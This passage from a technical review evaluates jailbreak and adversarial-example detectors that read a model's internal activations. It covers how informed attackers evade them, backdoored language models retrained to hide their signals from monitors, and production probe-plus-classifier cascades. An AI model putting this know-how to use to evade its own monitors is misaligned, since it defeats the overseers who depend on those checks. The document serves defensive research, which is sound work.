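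The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at a 1% false alarm rate, because the suffixes are improbable text. At the same rate, the internal detectors caught almost none on those models. The filter is weak against fluent attacks, and SAA alone accounts for about half of its average detection rate on the two Llama models. It could still be a useful addition. On Llama-3, where the linear probe caught no SAA prompts, combining the filter with the probe would raise average detection from 41.6% to at least 49.9%, with a false alarm rate of at most about 1.4%.

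### How reference examples move the blind spot

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether adding examples of a missed attack helps a detector catch it. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold each time to give 5% false alarms and averaged the results over three sets of references.

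| Model | SAA caught: original | Control | SAA-like references | Other families caught: original | Control | SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new SAA-like references fixed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but detection of the other eleven families fell by about six points on Llama-3 and seven on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control as with the new references, so they probably didn't cause that drop. On Mistral, detection of SAA didn't improve, and detection of the other families fell to less than a quarter of its level in the control. Developers therefore need to retest every family after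 adding examples of one, at least if the detector works by ranking references.

With the test prompts and the isolation forest fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which references were randomly chosen. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the full evaluation with 50 random seeds, the seed in MTK's published configuration had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but results from a single published configuration may still make a detector look better than it is.

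### One layer or several on unseen attacks

Detectors that read one layer rank most unfamiliar attacks above harmless prompts, but they miss more than half at a 1% false-alarm rate and can miss an entire family. Reading only one layer doesn't seem to be the main cause, because MTK reads many layers and also missed SAA on Llama-3. MTK scored SAA above most harmless prompts but below its detection threshold, whereas the linear probe barely ranked SAA above harmless prompts (AUROC 0.586). Sim and Park's tests on held-out datasets suggest that reading several layers does help.

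Choosing layers on one model and reusing them on another is riskier. HiddenDetect reported its clearest separation at layers 22 to 24 of a vision-language model built on Vicuna. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, HiddenDetect's average AUROC was 0.930 on Vicuna and 0.893 on Llama-2, from which Vicuna derives, but only 0.591 on Llama-3 and 0.626 on Mistral. The refusal direction may also transfer badly, so these results don't isolate the effect of layer choice.

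Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested more directly whether settings carry over to another model. At each layer in a chosen range, their detector finds the stored activations nearest to the new prompt's and calculates what share of them are malicious, then averages these shares across the range. They chose the settings on two vision-language models, including the layer range, which they expressed as relative depth. They then applied these settings to a third model, Gemma-4-E2B, with reference activations from that model. F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Resetting only the threshold raised these to 0.79 and 0.98, so the layer range transferred fairly well but the threshold did not. They left another model, SmolVLM2, out of the selection because no setting they tried met their limit on false alarms.

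Researchers still need to compare single-layer and multi-layer detectors using the same classifier, training data and held-out attack families, with real users' prompts as the harmless examples. MTK and the linear probe differ in too many other ways to settle the question, and Sim and Park didn't separate their results by attack method. Early layers need the same kind of test because they would give the most warning. The shallowest layer in Fomin's comparison is about 60% of the way through the network. Kale and Vishwanath included early layers, which transferred worst overall, but they tested only prompt injections in agents.

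These studies also do not show how many attack families a probe needs in training before it detects a new one. Researchers could add families one at a time and measure how well the probe detects the rest. BASIS comes closest to this with its single-type and mixed probes, but its templates are too similar for the result to be good evidence about a new kind of attack.

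## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

Nearly all the detection rates above come from attacks whose designers ignored the detector. An attacker who knows that a detector reads the network's activations can look for inputs that fool the network without setting off the detector. How well this works depends on how much the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner distinguish three cases. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but cannot inspect the trained detector. An attacker with full access also has the detector's weights and can calculate how any change to the input affects its score.

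### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the one that Metzen and colleagues attached to the inner layers of a ResNet. That detector caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. They also tried a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of those images and raised false alarms on 28% of clean ones. It caught none of the images from an attacker with full access.

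The detector forced the attacker to change the images more, raising the average distance between the original and attacked images by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the two still looked identical. An attacker with limited knowledge did almost as well as one with full access. In a test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data, and 84% of the images designed to evade one also evaded the other. Allowing changes 28% larger raised that share to 98%.

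The other nine detectors also failed against attackers with full access. The one that held up best randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether the answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large as they would without the detector, though the changes were still invisible. The detector caught 60% of images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. A detection rate against informed attackers is therefore an upper limit that may fall when someone finds a stronger attack.

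Two of the failures were due more to the images than to the attacker's knowledge. One detector worked on handwritten digits because clean digits have blank borders and the attacks left faint marks there, but on CIFAR-10 it found no difference between clean and attacked images. Another measured how typical an image's last hidden activation was of its class. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

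### Why a detector shares the classifier's weakness

A detector that is itself a neural network computes its score from the same pixels as the classifier, using the same kind of arithmetic, so small, coordinated pixel changes can shift that score too. The attacker now needs both a wrong label and a low detector score, but can usually achieve both by adjusting an image's 3,072 values.

If the two requirements call for perpendicular changes of equal size, meeting both takes a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as meeting one, an increase of about 41%. The 34% increase for Metzen and colleagues' detector is close to this, although real networks are not linear and the two requirements may not have called for changes of equal size.

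The attacker's task is harder if fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector. Yun and colleagues measured this conflict for Recovery Testing, the half of their detector that reconstructs earlier activations from the last one. On 1,000 attacked images, they compared the direction of pixel change that most increases the classifier's error with the one that most lowers the Recovery Testing score. The two directions were opposed in 99.8% of cases, with a median cosine of −0.76. Evading this test therefore tends to make the attack on the classifier less effective, at least for small changes. The directions that lower the detector's two scores had a median cosine of −0.05, so lowering one score usually does little to raise the other.

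Another approach is to retrain the classifier so that attacks are easier to detect. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, found that attacked images form clusters in the last layer that overlap with those of the classes they imitate. They trained a network to place attacked images in a cluster of their own. Across seven attacks, including some with full access, this lowered the worst-case attack success rate by up to 45% on handwritten digits and 27% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier detectors. However, the developer has to train the network for this purpose, whereas most detectors discussed so far work on an existing model.

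### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half that size, which is another reason to doubt claims of robust detection.

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system succeeds on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Let $R_{\text{detect}}(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images on which it fails. For an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject anything, let $R_{\text{classify}}(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images for which some version within $\varepsilon$ gets a wrong label. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier from the detector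 such that

$$R_{\text{classify}}(\varepsilon/2) \le R_{\text{detect}}(\varepsilon).$$

The new classifier first gives the image to the detector. If the detector returns a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the image is an altered version of a clean photograph of a cat, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away from it, and the detector succeeds on that photograph. The search must find something, because the clean photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the altered image, and so at most $\varepsilon$ from the clean photograph. The detector accepts an image within that distance only if it labels the image correctly, so the answer must be "cat".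 Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The construction's weakness is that it has to search too many images. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image could only stay the same or rise or fall by a fixed amount, there would be $3^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector, even if no equally fast robust classifier exists.

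Tramèr doubts that the extra computation explains much, because the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and existing evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power. This argument is based on experience with current methods and is not a proof. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives an equally slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

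Tramèr used the theorem as a quick check on published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied a classifier with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 10 of its 255 brightness levels, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their figures may be accurate for attackers who don't know about the detector. The theorem conflicts only with the stronger claim that the detectors would withstand any attack of that size.

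Two defences with mathematically proven accuracy closely fit the predicted relationship. A detector has a proven accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and a classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4.

The theorem is much less informative about jailbreaks because it assumes a clean original and a limit on how much the attacker can change it, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole prompt. It therefore neither rules out a robust jailbreak detector nor gives a reason to expect one.

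### A newer detector under informed attack

Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against attackers with full access, who could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. They counted the defence as successful unless the attack both changed the label and passed the detector. The table gives the defence's success rate on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The ranges cover three versions of the attack, which put different weight on evading the detector.

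| Defence | 5% false alarms | 25% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with an ordinary classifier | 20.7–23.4% | 44.5–54.3% | 68.5–74.8% |
| Detector with an adversarially trained classifier | 93.3–93.6% | 94.0–95.4% | 96.3–97.3% |

With an ordinary classifier and a realistic threshold, the attacker succeeded more than 75% of the time. Two earlier detectors did worse, at about 19% even with a 25% false alarm rate.

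The second row is much better, but it doesn't measure the detector's contribution, because an adversarially trained classifier has learned to label attacked images correctly and resists many attacks by itself. We can still use Tramèr's theorem to check whether the combined result is believable. By the theorem, the result implies a classifier robust to changes of up to 4 levels, and the best accuracy for such a classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 79%. Allowing for the 5% of false alarms, the combined system would beat that figure only if its classifier labelled more than about 90% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, so the result isn't necessarily a breakthrough.

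Under a different attack with full access, the detector and ordinary classifier together had a success rate of 33.7% at the same limit on pixel changes and 5% false alarms. BEYOND, the detector with the larger pretrained model, scored 13.8%, and four others scored zero. When pixel changes were limited to about a third of that size, BEYOND did better, at 88.4% compared with 75.4%. The table's lower figures of 20.7–23.4% are another example of a stronger attack reducing a detector's apparent robustness. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that even stronger attacks have yet to be tried.

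An attack that used only the classifier's answers and ignored the detector was much less successful. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but with the detector in place the defence succeeded 97.6% of the time. The detector may therefore be useful against attackers who don't know about it, though it offers little protection against those who have its weights.

### Detectors that fail in different ways

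Several detectors are harder to evade than one if inputs that escape one tend to trigger another. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested this on language models with an ensemble called SafetyNet, which raises an alarm if any of its four detectors does. Two are autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct benign patterns. The third uses PCA to look for unusual patterns along a few main directions, and the fourth uses Mahalanobis distance.

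The researchers used models with a backdoor, meaning that a trigger word in the prompt makes them misbehave, and retrained the models to hide the internal signs of it. A jailbreak is different because an ordinary user can change the prompt but not the model.

Before the models learned to hide these signs, SafetyNet's accuracy averaged 98.9% over five models. Afterwards it averaged 89.8%, but for Llama-3-8B it fell from 100% to 69.1%. SafetyNet's detectors partly compensated for one another. In one test on Llama-3, hiding from the other detectors raised the PCA detector's accuracy from 33.6% to 100%. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that the information had moved into a form that PCA can detect.

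The simulated attacker knew that monitors look for unusual patterns but not which detectors were in use, and each round of retraining targeted a single measure. An attacker who targeted all four detectors in the ensemble at once would be a much harder test. The ensemble may also raise many false alarms. For a second, subtler backdoor, SafetyNet needed a threshold only half a standard deviation above the benign average. If benign scores were normally distributed, each detector would flag about 31% of harmless inputs at that threshold.

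Chaudhary and Barez also cite Luke Bailey and colleagues, who found in 2024 that attackers who know about a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations can evade it.

### Probes as a cheap first check

Developers have responded by using probes alongside other safeguards. A probe adds so little computation that it can check all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a slower classifier. A false alarm then leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so developers can set the probe's threshold lower and catch more attacks.

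*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Google's Gemini models. The system looks for users seeking help with cyberattacks. It lets through prompts that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a higher one. A separate language model reads the prompts that score in between and decides whether to flag them.

Their probe reads every token of the prompt at a single middle layer of the model. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking with a language model. The table compares its errors with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash used alone as a classifier.

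| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
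| Requests disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On long prompts, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks, because a few harmful tokens had little effect on the average. The probe in the table avoids this dilution by taking the highest score over short windows of tokens.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. In one comparison, the combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error overlap. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even when many attacks are missed. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Even the disguised requests in the table were a fairly mild test, since their author didn't adjust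 them in response to the probe's scores.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores the whole exchange, including the answer as the model writes it. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from a small language model also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the two almost equally.

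The company ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

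| System | Computing cost | Harmless and other real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

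The new system clearly uses less compute, but the ranking by robustness is less certain. If the attempts were independent, one discovery in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 per thousand measured for the oldest system. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Paid participants found no such method for the system with two classifiers and no probe either, but experts outside the programme later found one using considerable effort and automated tools.

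Part of the benefit comes from combining different kinds of evidence. On about 7,000 earlier attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, although the researchers chose the weighting on the same data they used for testing. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

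However, an attacker who keeps the probe's score below its threshold never faces the second-stage classifier, so the arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms but doesn't remove the probe's weakness. Running both checks on everything would force the attacker to evade both, but it would cost much more. Keeping the probe's weights and scores secret also helps, because outsiders then have at most limited knowledge of the detector. But Carlini and Wagner's tests with separately trained detectors suggest that secrecy may not be enough.

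Human effort may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It compared its automated system with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Defenders can use such a system to find weaknesses first, but attackers may eventually build their own.

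The same questions arise when the monitor targets the model's own misconduct rather than a user's request. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitoring activations has become more urgent at Anthropic because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey sees a need to improve and evaluate activation monitors as well as deploy them.
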